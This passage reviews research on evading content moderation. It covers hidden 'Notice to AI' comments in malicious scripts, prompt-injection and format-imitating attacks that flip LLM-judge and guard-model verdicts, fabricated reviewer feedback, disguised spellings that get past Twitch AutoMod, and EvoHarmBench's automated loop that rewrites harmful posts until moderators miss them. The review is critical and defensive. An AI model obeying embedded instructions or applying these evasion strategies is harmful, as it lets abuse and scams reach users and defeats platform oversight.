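Researchers can find the hidden text by scanning the web, but only the advertising platform can see the moderator's verdict and compare it with the verdict on the same page without the text, so the absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence that the attacks fail. Most of the earlier real examples that Unit 42 lists were milder, such as hidden "hire me" prompts in CVs and attempts to get favourable reviews of academic papers.

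### Cloudflare's test on malicious scripts

Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering websites, found a similar attempt in March 2026. It checks Workers, the small programs its customers run on the network, for abuse. One script contained thousands of lines of repetitive "Notice to AI" messages in several languages, written as comments, which are notes in the code that don't affect what the program does.

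Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how well such comments work. The company took 100 scripts it had confirmed as malicious or abusive, scattered different numbers of reassuring comments through them, and asked seven unnamed models for verdicts in a total of 18,400 calls. It divided the models into "frontier" models and faster, cheaper ones.

The comments affected the models differently. One of the cheaper models detected 90% of the scripts without added comments but only 67% with 20 comments. Another flagged more scripts as the number of comments grew, reaching 91% at 1,000. One frontier model's detection rate hardly changed with small numbers of comments but rose from 67% to 76% at 1,000.

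Cloudflare argues that the proportion of comments matters more than their number. When comments made up less than 1% of a file, the models detected 53.3% of the scripts on average, compared with a baseline of 67.3%. When comments made up more than 25%, detection reached 99%. According to the company, a few comments nudge the model towards "benign", while a large number looks like fraud.

File size could more simply explain much of this pattern. The models detected nearly all scripts under 500 KB but only 12–18% of those over 3 MB, with or without comments. The proportion of a file taken up by comments depends heavily on the file's size. At 100 bytes per comment, 20 comments make up less than 1% of a file only if it is larger than 200 KB, and 1,000 comments make up more than 25% only if it is smaller than 400 KB. The low-proportion group therefore contains more of the large files that models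 miss anyway, while the high-proportion group contains small files that they nearly always catch.

A rough calculation shows that size alone could produce the whole drop. Suppose there were only two kinds of file, small ones that the models always detect and large ones that they detect 15% of the time. If 62% of the files are small, average detection is close to the baseline, and if 45% are small, it matches the low-proportion figure:

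$$0.62 \times 100\% + 0.38 \times 15\% \approx 67.7\%, \qquad 0.45 \times 100\% + 0.55 \times 15\% \approx 53.3\%.$$

This could happen even if the comments had no effect. A fair test would compare files of similar size with and without comments. Cloudflare made such a comparison, and in the one size group it discusses, adding 20 comments *raised* detection by 4.9 percentage points.

Size can't explain everything, because the cheaper model that fell from 90% to 67% judged the same scripts each time. Some models probably are open to this kind of persuasion, but the 14-point average drop doesn't reliably measure the comments' effect.

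The 99% figure is the detection rate among usable answers only. Cloudflare left malformed answers out of the comparison by proportion, and at 1,000 comments two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer. All 100 scripts were malicious, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have been just as suspicious of a harmless script full of comments.

Even the result for large files may partly reflect missing input rather than the models' judgement. Cloudflare had to shorten 47 scripts to fit the models' input limits, the highest of which was 2.8 MB. No model can have received all of a file larger than 3 MB, and the missing part may sometimes have contained the malicious code.

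### From scripts to posts

Most posts are far shorter than these scripts. On X, where non-paying accounts are limited to 280 characters, a 70-character instruction would fill a quarter of a full-length post. The 1% and 25% thresholds are not meaningful at that length. A long shop listing or a web page behind an advert is more like the scripts, because a short instruction can be a tiny part of the text the model receives.

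Embedded instructions are also easier to remove from code than from posts. A program runs the same way without its comments, so a platform can delete them before the model reviews the code. The platform can't safely delete the sentences in a post that look like instructions, because any sentence might be part of the message. The poster might be quoting an embedded instruction to warn others about it, or joking about AI moderators.

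The finding that repetition exposes an attacker plausibly applies to posts. If a poster copies the same reassurance dozens of times, the model can treat the repetition as a strong sign of evasion, and a simple pattern filter can match the repeated text.

### Experiments on models used as judges

More measurements exist for language models that grade or compare texts, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define such a judge as

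$$R = P_\theta(X, C),$$

where $X$ is the material to evaluate, $C$ is the context, such as instructions and criteria, and $R$ is the resulting score, label or ranking from a model with parameters $\theta$. A language-model moderator fits this definition, with a post as $X$, the policy as $C$ and the verdict as $R$. The poster is supposed to control only $X$, and an embedded instruction is an attempt to make part of $X$ act as $C$.

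Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, attacked five LLM judges and found all of them vulnerable. A plain order to give a high score worked 29.8% of the time on Claude 3 Opus, 32.4% on GPT-4 and 57.5–66.7% on three open models. Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, tested two small open models that chose the better of two answers. Plain instructions changed only about 5% of their choices, compared with just over 1% for random text of similar length.

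AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied moderation itself and reached a more reassuring conclusion, judging the models they tested robust to both perturbations and prompt injection. *Guardians of digital safety* covers OpenAI's moderation model, Llama Guard 3 and general models from the GPT, Gemini, Llama, Claude and Gemma families, tested on posts from X, Amazon reviews and news articles.

Success depends heavily on the kind of attack, which explains some of the apparent contradiction between these results. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) found that plain instructions mostly failed against five guard models, but text imitating the format of the moderation task usually worked. The table compares that study with the two on judges.

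| Study and models | What counted as success | Plain instruction | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maloyan and Namiot: Gemma 3 27B and 4B, Llama 3.2 3B | Score moved by 2 points or comparison changed | 57.5–66.7% | 60.1–73.8% |
| Maloyan and Namiot: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | Same | 29.8–32.4% | 42.9–45.7% |
| Maloyan and colleagues: Qwen2.5 3B, Falcon3 3B | Preferred answer changed | 5.1–5.4% | 31.2–32.4% |
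| Kanwat: Shieldstral 3B, Llama Guard 3 1B, ShieldGemma 2B, Qwen3Guard 0.6B, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Verdict changed from unsafe to safe | 0.7–20.2% | 93.4–100% |

Plain instructions succeeded at most 7% of the time against four of the five guard models, so someone who tested only those instructions could judge the four models robust and miss an attack that almost always works on them. The 93.4–100% range somewhat overstates the attacker's success because it uses the best of 52 variants for each model, chosen after the results were known. It also covers only harmful texts that the model originally flagged, and ShieldGemma flagged 168 of 600.

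The success rate also depends on how success is defined. If a judge lowers a post's toxicity rating by two points, from 9 to 7 out of 10, a platform that acts on anything above 5 would still remove it. When Maloyan and Namiot counted changes in the verdict itself, the rate for plain instructions dropped to 16.9–43.2%. Their stated margins of error, about four percentage points for each open model, are also too narrow for 200 trials, where about seven would be normal.

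The type of task probably matters too. In the same study, plain instructions worked 63.4% of the time when the judge predicted which answer people would prefer, but 38.9% when it reviewed code. Preferences leave more room for doubt than errors in a program do. By the same logic, an instruction would be less likely to get an open threat past a moderator than a borderline joke, though none of these studies tested that directly.

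The larger models resisted better than the open ones, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are several generations old, so the table is a better guide to small guard models than to the best models of late 2026.

### False feedback from a reviewer

Text from outside the post can also change a verdict. In some moderation systems, a model gives a first opinion, a human reviewer comments on it, and the model then decides again. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the reviewer's comment is false.

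Each model first labelled a post as hateful or normal, then labelled it again after receiving a fabricated comment that supported the wrong label. Some comments only contradicted the model. Others offered a different definition of hate, a misleading interpretation of the post, or both. For example, a comment might defend a hateful post as humour or claim that a harmless post contained coded abuse.

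The table shows each model's accuracy on SBIC, a collection of social-media posts about stereotypes and social bias, before and after adding the comment that lowered that model's accuracy most.

| Model | All posts | Hateful posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% → 63.4% | 77.7% → 56.1% | 90.1% → 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84.8% → 43.7% | 89.3% → 53.8% | 80.2% → 33.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3% → 45.1% | 65.0% → 59.8% | 91.5% → 30.3% |
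| Qwen3 8B | 75.9% → 22.3% | 85.2% → 38.1% | 66.6% → 6.4% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 were almost equally accurate at the start, but Gemini lost twice as many points. A platform that chose its model by ordinary accuracy would not have predicted this difference. GPT-5.1 withstood bare contradiction fairly well, at 80.5%, and gave way only when the comment offered reasons.

Most models were easier to manipulate into flagging harmless posts than into passing hateful ones. GPT-5.1 was a slight exception on SBIC, where its accuracy fell by 21.5 points on hateful posts and 19.5 on harmless ones. On the second dataset, which contains more indirect hate, its accuracy fell by 15 points on hateful posts and 32 on harmless ones, in line with most models. Unlike most models, Llama 3.1 8B was easier to manipulate into passing hateful posts.

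When GPT-5.1 received a neutral request to reconsider after the false comment, its accuracy fell by a further 9–14%. A second false comment with a different kind of argument also lowered accuracy further.

### What this means for appeals and reports

An appeal resembles the false comments that defended hateful posts, because an author who wants a post restored has good reason to call it a joke or a quotation. If the platform gives the model this explanation along with the model's earlier verdict, a persuasive author may get a rule-breaking post restored. However, the comments in the experiment claimed to come from a reviewer, and a model might give less weight to a defence labelled as the author's own.

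For most of these models, user reports may be the greater risk. The models' verdicts changed most easily from harmless to hateful, and someone who wants to silence another user can exploit this by reporting a harmless post and explaining at length why it is secretly hateful. A platform can limit this risk by using reports only to trigger review and keeping their wording out of the prompt.

Appeals are harder to protect because they are meant to supply information that the first decision lacked. A model that ignores the poster's explanation will mostly repeat its original decision, including its mistakes. Lu and colleagues suggest checking reviewers' claims in future work, and posters' claims could be checked the same way. For instance, if a poster says a sentence is a quotation, someone can look for the source.

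Defences were also tested on two of the smaller models. Telling Qwen3 8B to make a fresh assessment without relying on the feedback raised its accuracy on SBIC from 22.3% to 44.3%, still far below the original 75.9%. The same instruction raised Gemma 4 E4B's accuracy by only 2.3 points. Adding a correct reviewer comment before the false one raised Qwen's accuracy to 53.7%, but mainly because the model then labelled nearly everything hateful. It was right on 99.8% of the hateful posts and 7.6% of the harmless ones. To use this defence, a real platform would also have to know which comment was correct.

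Neumann and colleagues argue that models should only assist people in moderation decisions, because users must be able to contest a decision and a model can't take responsibility for it. The feedback experiment by Lu and colleagues adds a practical reason to keep a person in charge of appeals. However, people can be persuaded too, and the experiment did not give human moderators the same false comments.

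### Defences against embedded instructions

The simplest defence is to tell the model to ignore any instructions in the post. Kanwat found that this did not stop the format-imitating attacks on Shieldstral. The warning does not help because those attacks contain no instructions. Keeping the policy in a separate section of the prompt was not enough either, since gpt-oss-safeguard does this and the strongest attack still succeeded against it.

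Removing text that readers can't see would address cases like the scam advert. Cloudflare similarly recommends deleting all comments from code before analysis, but did not measure the benefit. A platform could also compare a page's code with the text it displays and flag hidden messages to AI systems for review. Neither measure helps when the instruction is visible.

Filters can search posts for wording typical of embedded instructions. Maloyan and Namiot tested a pattern filter that let through 32.1% of plain instructions and 63.7% of instructions that a search program had adapted to the judge. Combining it with a trained classifier and a check for statistically unusual text reduced these figures to 18.5% and 42.1%. The test did not measure how many honest posts the filters would block.

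A vote among different models worked better. Plain instructions succeeded 18.7% of the time against a mixed committee of five, compared with an average of 46.3% against single judges. For adapted instructions, the rates were 26.8% and 56.2%. A vote helps because an instruction that fools one model often fails on another. Plain instructions that worked on one open model also worked on other open models 62.6% of the time, but on GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus only 28.7% of the time. Maloyan and Namiot report still lower rates for committees of seven, but those rates are hard to interpret because the study describes only five judges. Every extra model also makes each post more expensive to moderate.

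Further training produced the largest measured improvement. Kanwat trained Shieldstral to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part, so that adding text to a harmful passage should not lower the score. Attack success fell from 75% to 0.8–1.6%, even for variants not in the training data, and the model separated harmful from harmless text almost as well as before.

The protection failed against an attacker who could see the model's scores and keep adjusting the text, and 47 of 50 harmful requests got past the trained model. In 26 of those 47 cases, ordinary harmless text also worked, so about half of the remaining weakness came from diluting the request rather than imitating the prompt. Marking the start and end of the content with special tokens reduced the number of successful attacks from 47 to 34. This attacker is stronger than most posters, who can see a score only if the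 platform publishes its guard model or offers it as a scoring service.

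## Keyword filters and human reviewers on disguised posts

A keyword filter can't follow an instruction embedded in a post, and a human reviewer can see that the poster wrote it, so both could back up a language-model moderator. However, a filter finds only words that resemble an entry on its list, and a reviewer can judge only the posts that reach the review queue.

### Longer word lists and more false positives

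A platform can make a keyword filter catch more disguised words by adding entries, matching other forms of the same word, or accepting near matches, but these changes also tend to flag more innocent comments. Sood, Antin and Churchill, in *Using Crowdsourcing to Improve Profanity Detection*, measured this trade-off in 2012 on 6,354 comments from a social news site. Crowdworkers judged that 9.4% of the comments contained profanity, disguised or not.

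The last column of the table, derived from the precision and recall figures, gives the number of comments without profanity that each method would flag in every 1,000 comments.

| Method | Recall | Precision | False positives per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List shared among forum owners | 20% | 64% | 11 |
| List built by an online community | 37% | 56% | 27 |
| Both lists | 39% | 52% | 34 |
| Both lists, plus other forms of each word | 41% | 49% | 40 |
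| Community list, plus near matches | 42% | 55% | 32 |
| Trained classifier | 42% | 84% | 8 |
| Classifier, community list or near matches | 64% | 62% | 37 |

Recall doubles between the first row and the fourth, while false positives nearly quadruple. This is probably because people add the most obvious swear words to a list first, and later entries more often have innocent meanings.

To find near matches, the researchers used edit distance, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or change to turn one word into another. "1d10t" is three changes from "idiot", but "riot" is only two and "idiom" only one. A threshold loose enough to catch the disguised word would therefore also catch the innocent ones. An early version of the filter flagged "shirt" and the name "Mike".

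Sood and colleagues kept near matching from flagging ordinary words and names by exempting any word in an English dictionary or a list of first names. Near matching then raised the community list's recall by five points but added about five false positives per 1,000 comments. It also means the platform doesn't have to list the thousands of spellings that one short word can have. But because of the exemption, near matching can't catch a disguise that is itself an ordinary word.

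The trained classifier, a simple model that learned from word stems and word pairs, matched the best filter's recall with about a quarter of its false positives. Combining the two raised recall to 64%, so they must often have caught different comments, but the combination still missed more than a third of the profanity. The study did not separate disguised swearing from plain swearing, and the lists' recall on disguised words alone was probably lower than the table suggests.

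### How the Twitch audit worked

Twitch is a live-streaming platform where viewers comment in a chat beside the video. Its AutoMod tool holds suspicious messages until the streamer or a moderator approves or rejects them. Streamers choose which categories to filter and set each to one of five levels, from no filtering to maximum. Twitch says AutoMod uses machine learning, so it is more than a word list.

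Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod in December 2024 and January 2025. They created streams that only they could see and used three bots. One sent messages to the chat, another recorded the messages that appeared, and the third received AutoMod's notices of held messages. Some messages reached neither the second bot nor the third. Most of these contained slurs, and the researchers suspect that a platform-wide filter blocked them before AutoMod could check them.

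The researchers sent more than 107,000 comments from four datasets. They set the filters for disability, misogyny, race and religion, and sexuality and gender to the maximum level.

| Dataset | Hateful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC, real social-media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate, written by people to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen, indirect hate written by GPT-3 | 7% | 2% |
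| Implicit Hate Corpus, indirect hate from Twitter | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

The audit's most quoted figure, that up to 94% of hateful messages got through, comes from the Implicit Hate Corpus. The DynaHate result is arguably worse, because AutoMod flagged hateful and harmless messages at the same rate, so a flag didn't indicate whether a message was hateful. Nearly three-quarters of the harmless DynaHate messages it flagged contained swearing.

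Some of the "harmless" SBIC posts may have deserved a flag. The researchers counted a post as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive, so they labeled a post harmless even if some annotators had found it offensive.

### AutoMod's reliance on slurs

To find out what triggered AutoMod, the researchers took 110 hateful SBIC posts that it had not flagged, none of which contained a slur. When they replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for that group, AutoMod flagged all 110.

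For the reverse test, the researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and asked GPT-4o to use each one in educational, supportive or neutral sentences. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at the middle setting and 98.5% at the maximum, although Twitch's guidelines explicitly allow empowering uses of words that might otherwise break its rules. The blocked sentences included a statement that all LGBTQ people should live freely. Because every test sentence was built around a sensitive phrase, the percentages don't measure how often AutoMod interrupts ordinary chat.

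A stricter AutoMod setting barely helped with indirect hate. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, recall rose from 5.3% at the lowest active level to 6.4% at the maximum. The stricter setting makes AutoMod more sensitive to suspicious words, so it makes little difference when a message contains none.

Shukla and colleagues also tested disguised phrases. They had GPT-4o write seven sentences for each of 50 sensitive phrases, one with the phrase intact and six with it altered.

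| Change to the phrase | Flagged by AutoMod |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Respelled to sound the same | 42% |
| Spaces added | 22% |
| Punctuation added | 20% |
| Several changes combined | 14% |
| Letters masked with symbols | 4% |
| Letters reversed | 0% |

Most of the altered phrases are easy to read, although reversed letters would slow many people down. The researchers did not test readability. The sentences around the phrases also differed and were not necessarily hateful, so the test measures whether AutoMod recognises a sensitive phrase. Some of its decisions to let a sentence through may have been correct.

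AutoMod caught every version of certain very common terms, including one notorious racial slur, except the reversed one. Twitch may have prepared for variants of the worst words but not of less common ones.

The audit shows that a deployed system can use machine learning and still behave much like a keyword filter. Hateful posters can avoid it without any disguise by leaving out slurs, while it holds messages from people who discuss prejudice. AutoMod also did not take the rest of the conversation into account, flagging the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether or not the researchers mixed in harmless ones.

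Language models given Twitch's guidelines did better on the same kind of data. But Twitch has to judge live chat messages almost immediately, which may explain why it uses a less capable tool.

### Readers who know the slang and reviewers who don't

People differ greatly in what they can decode, although human moderation is often treated as the standard that software should reach. Ordinary readers can do very well when they only have to notice a message, as when 92% recognised highlighted words in a review. A paid reviewer must also understand what the words mean to the people using them and decide whether the post breaks a policy.

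*Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports how well 24 children aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models that are now old understood 100 expressions used by children born since 2010. "Let him cook", for example, can encourage a player who is doing well or mock one who is about to fail. The table shows how often each group explained an expression's basic meaning, recognised how it changes with context, and identified possible harm.

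| Group | Basic meaning | Effect of context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 11–14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Professional moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Claude | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 58% | 42% | 33% |

The moderators usually knew roughly what an expression meant but missed most of the harmful uses. They were about as good as the language models at spotting those uses and only slightly better than parents, so professional experience evidently doesn't make up for not knowing the slang.

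The children's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because children of the same age had helped the researchers work out what the expressions meant, and the children in the test saw screenshots while the adults filled in an online questionnaire. There were only 12 moderators, so small differences between the adult groups mean little. Most of this slang is everyday speech rather than evasion, but a poster who uses it to hide an insult benefits from the same gap in adults' knowledge.

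Reviewers may not notice when they have misunderstood a post. In Okatsu and colleagues' study of cybercrime messages on Discord, the students rated their confidence after searching the web and reading the full channel history. Their ratings averaged 78.5 out of 100 for interpretations that matched the reference and 75.8 for those that didn't. A platform that relies on reviewers to pass difficult posts to a specialist would miss many of these mistakes.

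People seem to have less trouble with rewording than with unfamiliar words. *HateBuffer* (2025) tested a tool that protects moderators from distress by paraphrasing the offensive parts of comments. People who judged the paraphrased comments were right 80% of the time, compared with 79% for those who saw the originals, although they took longer. The tool was designed to preserve the meaning, whereas a poster who rewrites hate speech may want to leave the hostile part unsaid.

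### Eighteen seconds per post

The best data on professional reviewers' speed comes from Snapchat. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, asked 25 of the platform's moderators to judge 2,400 posts each. The moderators took 18 seconds per post on average, or about 200 posts an hour. When they saw only the post, the fastest moderator averaged under 7 seconds and the slowest averaged 45.

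The professionals' individual accuracy on those posts ranged from 73% to 92%. About 90% of the posts broke the policy, so someone who flagged everything would have scored about 90%. Crowdworkers supplied the reference labels, and the professionals may have been right in some of the disagreements.

The posts were not deliberately disguised, but nearly half of the moderators said the posts differed from their usual work, partly in slang, jargon and abbreviations. The researchers suspect this unfamiliarity slowed the moderators down at first.

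The researchers recorded the moderators' speed but set no deadline, so the study doesn't measure how much accuracy suffers under time pressure. The students who interpreted the Discord messages needed web searches and the channel history to understand most of them, and a reviewer could hardly do that research in the 18 seconds normally spent on a post. Reviewers of coded posts may therefore be limited more by research time than by reading speed.

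Highlighting the harmful words and labelling their role saved the Snapchat moderators 1.3 seconds per post without reducing accuracy. A general description of the rule the post supposedly broke saved no time. Highlights would be especially useful on a disguised post, but software would first have to find the hidden words. Even on undisguised posts, the best published model for the task had an F1 score of only 0.53, so the researchers used highlights made by people.

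### Posts that no reviewer sees

The readers who understand a coded insult best may be reluctant to report it. In Mehta and Giunchiglia's study, 76% of the children said they were reluctant to discuss worrying online interactions with their parents. Many also avoided reporting them because they expected adults to misunderstand or downplay the problem.

Hiring more reviewers would help only if the software ranked the right posts near the top of the queue. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 540,000 tweets sampled from one day in September 2022. Native speakers labelled the tweets, and the researchers ranked them using the best available trained classifier for each language. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores.

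This is a useful ranking, but it leaves reviewers with a great deal to read. On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or about 2,900 in a million. To find half of them, reviewers would have to read

$$0.032 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 32{,}000 \text{ tweets}.$$

Reviewing these tweets at Snapchat's average of 18 seconds each would take about 160 hours, or 20 eight-hour shifts. Roughly one in 22 of the tweets reviewed would be hateful. The other 1,450 or so hateful tweets would be among the 968,000 that nobody had read.

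Tonneau and colleagues simulated a better strategy, in which reviewers start with tweets that both look hateful and attract attention. With the platform's reported number of moderators, this prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% of the exposure to hateful tweets in English would cost about 1.3% of the platform's annual revenue. The researchers therefore blame spending decisions, rather than technical limits, for the hate that remains online.

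The argument for adding reviewers is convincing for ordinary hate speech, which classifiers rank fairly well, but much less so for disguised posts. Extra reviewers work down the list from the highest score, so they reach low-scoring posts last, if at all. Insults hidden in hotel reviews received scores that overlapped with those of harmless text, and no realistic number of reviewers could read that far down. More money would help clear a long queue but would not add the disguised posts missing from it.

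### Comparing moderators by type of disguise

The table combines these results with those for classifiers and language models. "Measured" means researchers tested that kind of moderator on that kind of disguise. "Inferred" means the answer follows from how the moderator works or from tests on other readers. "Unknown" means neither testing nor inference gives a reliable answer. The language-model column includes guard models, and the last column assumes the post reaches a reviewer. The percentages come from different tests, so they indicate rough strengths and weaknesses rather than an exact ranking.

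| Disguise | Keyword filter | Trained classifier | Language model | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | Inferred: misses spellings that are neither listed nor close to an entry | Measured: swapped letters or invisible characters got 21–47% of tweets past two older classifiers | Measured: GPT-4o missed 8–10% of altered English sentences; o3-mini missed about half of those with Chinese homophones | Inferred: good, since ordinary readers understand most of these changes |
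| Layout and formatting | Inferred: finds whole words but misses split or vertical ones | Measured: Perspective caught 1–6% of sentences hidden in reviews | Measured: GPT-4o caught 2–4% of the same sentences | Inferred: good, since most ordinary readers noticed the message |
| Coded words | Measured: a government list of drug slang found one in ten opioid tweets | Unknown | Measured: four models found 59% of opioid tweets when the slang was newly invented | Measured: professional moderators recognised the possible harm in 38% of youth slang |
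| Rewriting | Inferred: misses any rewrite that contains no listed word | Measured: three classifiers caught 17% of hateful posts recast as arguments | Measured: six general models caught 61% of the same posts | Inferred: fairly good, since annotators saw hostility in 85% of a sample |
| Embedded instructions | Inferred: unaffected | Inferred: can't follow them, but the added text may lower the score | Measured: from under 1% to 100% of guard models' verdicts changed, depending on the model and attack | Unknown: reviewers might believe a false claim of approval |

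## Fixed test sets and evaders who adapt

Many of the rates measured so far come from posts that researchers disguised once, before the moderator saw any of them. A real poster whose "you 1d10t" is removed can try another spelling a minute later, and tests of moderators differ in how much retrying they allow.

The simplest test measures how well a moderator catches violations in plain language, such as "you are an idiot". A harder one uses a fixed set of disguised posts. Both are *static tests*, because the posts stay the same whatever the moderator decides. In an adaptive test, the evader revises a flagged post and submits it again.

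A static test gives every moderator the same task and is easy to repeat, so it suits comparisons. But it can only check for disguises that someone has already thought of. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) tested one classifier on HateCheck, a static test, and against people trying to fool it. It classified 95% of HateCheck correctly, but 27.7% of the posts people wrote fooled it.

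Scores on a clean set and a disguised one are also comparable only if both use the same metric. *Yuvion LLM* (2026) divides its benchmark into "static" sets of typical violations and "dynamic" sets of disguised ones, but scores them with different metrics. The gap between a model's two scores therefore doesn't measure the effect of the disguise.

### How attempts add up

If each try has probability $p$ of passing and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $K$ tries passes is

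$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each independent try has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% with three tries and 97% with ten. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from chatbot research, in which one attack had 392 tries per request and the method it was meant to beat had one. With 392 independent tries, a 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success.

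In practice, repeated tries are not independent, partly because some posts are much harder to get through than others. Suppose a moderator always passes 30 of 100 disguised posts and always flags the other 70. The average chance of passing is 30%, but submitting each post three times still gets only those 30 through. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this variation when they repeated requests to a chatbot under different settings. The one-try success rate stayed near 20% under most settings, but success within 49 tries rose as the model's output became more random, because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

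Changing the disguise between tries can help an evader. In the three-attempt layout test by Yang and colleagues, later layouts got many posts past the moderator that earlier ones had not. An evader may also learn from each rejection and do better on the next try.

An experiment in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) allows a rough check of the formula. The researchers asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a BERT classifier would mark as safe. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two tries for each point. The researchers then retrained the classifier and repeated the task twice.

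| Round | Messages that passed | Score if tries were independent | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3% | 4.67 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 31.1% | 2.63 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 18.3% | 1.66 | 1.6 |

The actual scores are slightly below the prediction every time, so a second try helped almost as much as it would if tries were independent. The check is rough, because the published figures for a later round contradict one another. These workers could also write a completely new message for each try, whereas a scammer whose advert has to include a phone number has less freedom.

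### Datasets built by people trying to fool a model

After each round, Dinan and colleagues added the 1,000 messages that crowdworkers had gotten past the classifier to its training set, and the workers then had to beat the improved classifier. The researchers also trained other classifiers on the same number of offensive messages written with no classifier to beat. On held-out messages from all three rounds, training on the messages that had beaten a classifier produced an F1 score of 67.6%, compared with 41.8% for training on the other messages.

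People wrote differently when they were trying to beat a classifier. In samples of 100 messages, swearing fell from 13% to zero, while negation rose from 12% to 23% and figurative language from 11% to 19%. The workers also found a new weakness when the researchers let them reply within a conversation instead of writing stand-alone messages. Their average score rose again, from 1.6 to 2.89, because a reply such as "you should definitely do it" can be cruel in context even if it is harmless alone.

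A dataset collected this way becomes a static test once collection stops, and its results depend on which classifier people were trying to fool. The original BERT classifier had an F1 score of 83% on ordinary Wikipedia comments but zero on all three rounds of crowdworkers' messages. It was bound to score zero there because the researchers had kept only messages it missed. Any other model tested on those messages has an advantage, because they weren't selected for fooling it.

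Vidgen and colleagues used the method on a larger scale. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators produced DynaHate, a dataset of 41,255 hateful and harmless entries. (This is the dataset on which Twitch's AutoMod flagged both kinds at the same rate.) The share of entries that fooled the current classifier fell from 54.7% in the first round to 27.7% in the last. This drop probably understates the classifier's improvement, because the annotators were also getting better at fooling it.

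The classifier had also partly learned its annotators' habits. Its performance dropped substantially on entries by people whose writing was not in the training data, so the researchers made sure that about half of each test set came from such people.

In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to use emoji to fool a model trained on the four rounds of DynaHate. In the first round, more than 60% of their entries succeeded, a higher share than in DynaHate's first round. The model's F1 score was 0.85 on text but 0.49 on the new emoji posts. Retraining on about 2,000 emoji examples raised the emoji score to 0.77, and two more rounds did not improve it further.

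A model that has withstood one kind of disguise for years may have little protection against the next, though a modest amount of the right data can fix much of the problem. The levelling-off is harder to interpret because, as Kirk and colleagues warn, annotators can run out of ideas and start writing unrealistic or easy posts, so that later rounds also provide less to learn from.

Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) describe a similar German dataset in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*. They gave annotators translated English examples and newspaper sentences to work from, and collected 10,996 entries. They then tested other moderators on part of this fixed set, using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts.

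| Moderator | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, with five examples in the prompt | 0.83 |
| Target classifier, retrained on the dataset | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, with five examples | 0.78 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.70 |
| Target classifier, before retraining | 0.62 |
| Perspective | 0.61 |

The target classifier's first score is unfairly low, since about two-thirds of the entries are in the dataset because some version of it misclassified them. Its second score is too high because it had trained on entries from the same rounds. GPT-4's score measures how well it handled tricks that worked on a small German classifier. People trying to fool GPT-4 itself would have looked for different tricks.

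### How EvoHarmBench works

Annotators are slow and expensive, so Jian and colleagues automated the evader's role. Their benchmark, EvoHarmBench, starts from 5,002 disguised posts that escaped moderation on Chinese platforms. Two professional moderators labelled each post with its category, its plain meaning and the type of disguise, and a third checked the labels. Software then grouped similar posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts.

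The automated evader looks for one strategy that works across a whole cluster, much as a spammer would want a method that works for hundreds of adverts. A strategy is a written instruction for rewriting posts. Each round has five steps:

1. A rewriting model applies the current strategy to every post in the cluster.
2. The moderator being tested passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a short reason.
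3. A comparison model reads each rewrite next to its original and rates from 1 to 5 how well the harmful meaning survives. The benchmark converts this to a score from 0 to 1.
4. A reflection model reads the verdicts, reasons and ratings, works out whether the rewrites were too obvious or too obscure, and proposes a new strategy.
5. The new strategy replaces the old one only if it scores higher on the same posts.

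DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp does the rewriting, comparing and reflecting, and the loop runs for twelve rounds. For a cluster of $n$ posts, the score that decides whether to keep a strategy is

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x b_x c_x,$$

where $b_x$ is again 1 for a pass and 0 for a block, and $c_x$ is the score for preserved meaning. The final result is the readable attack success rate, which counts only rewrites with $b_x = 1$ and $c_x \ge 0.5$.

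For example, suppose a cluster has four posts. The moderator passes three rewrites, with meaning scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and blocks the fourth. The strategy's score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.44, and the readable attack success rate is 2 out of 4, or 50%.

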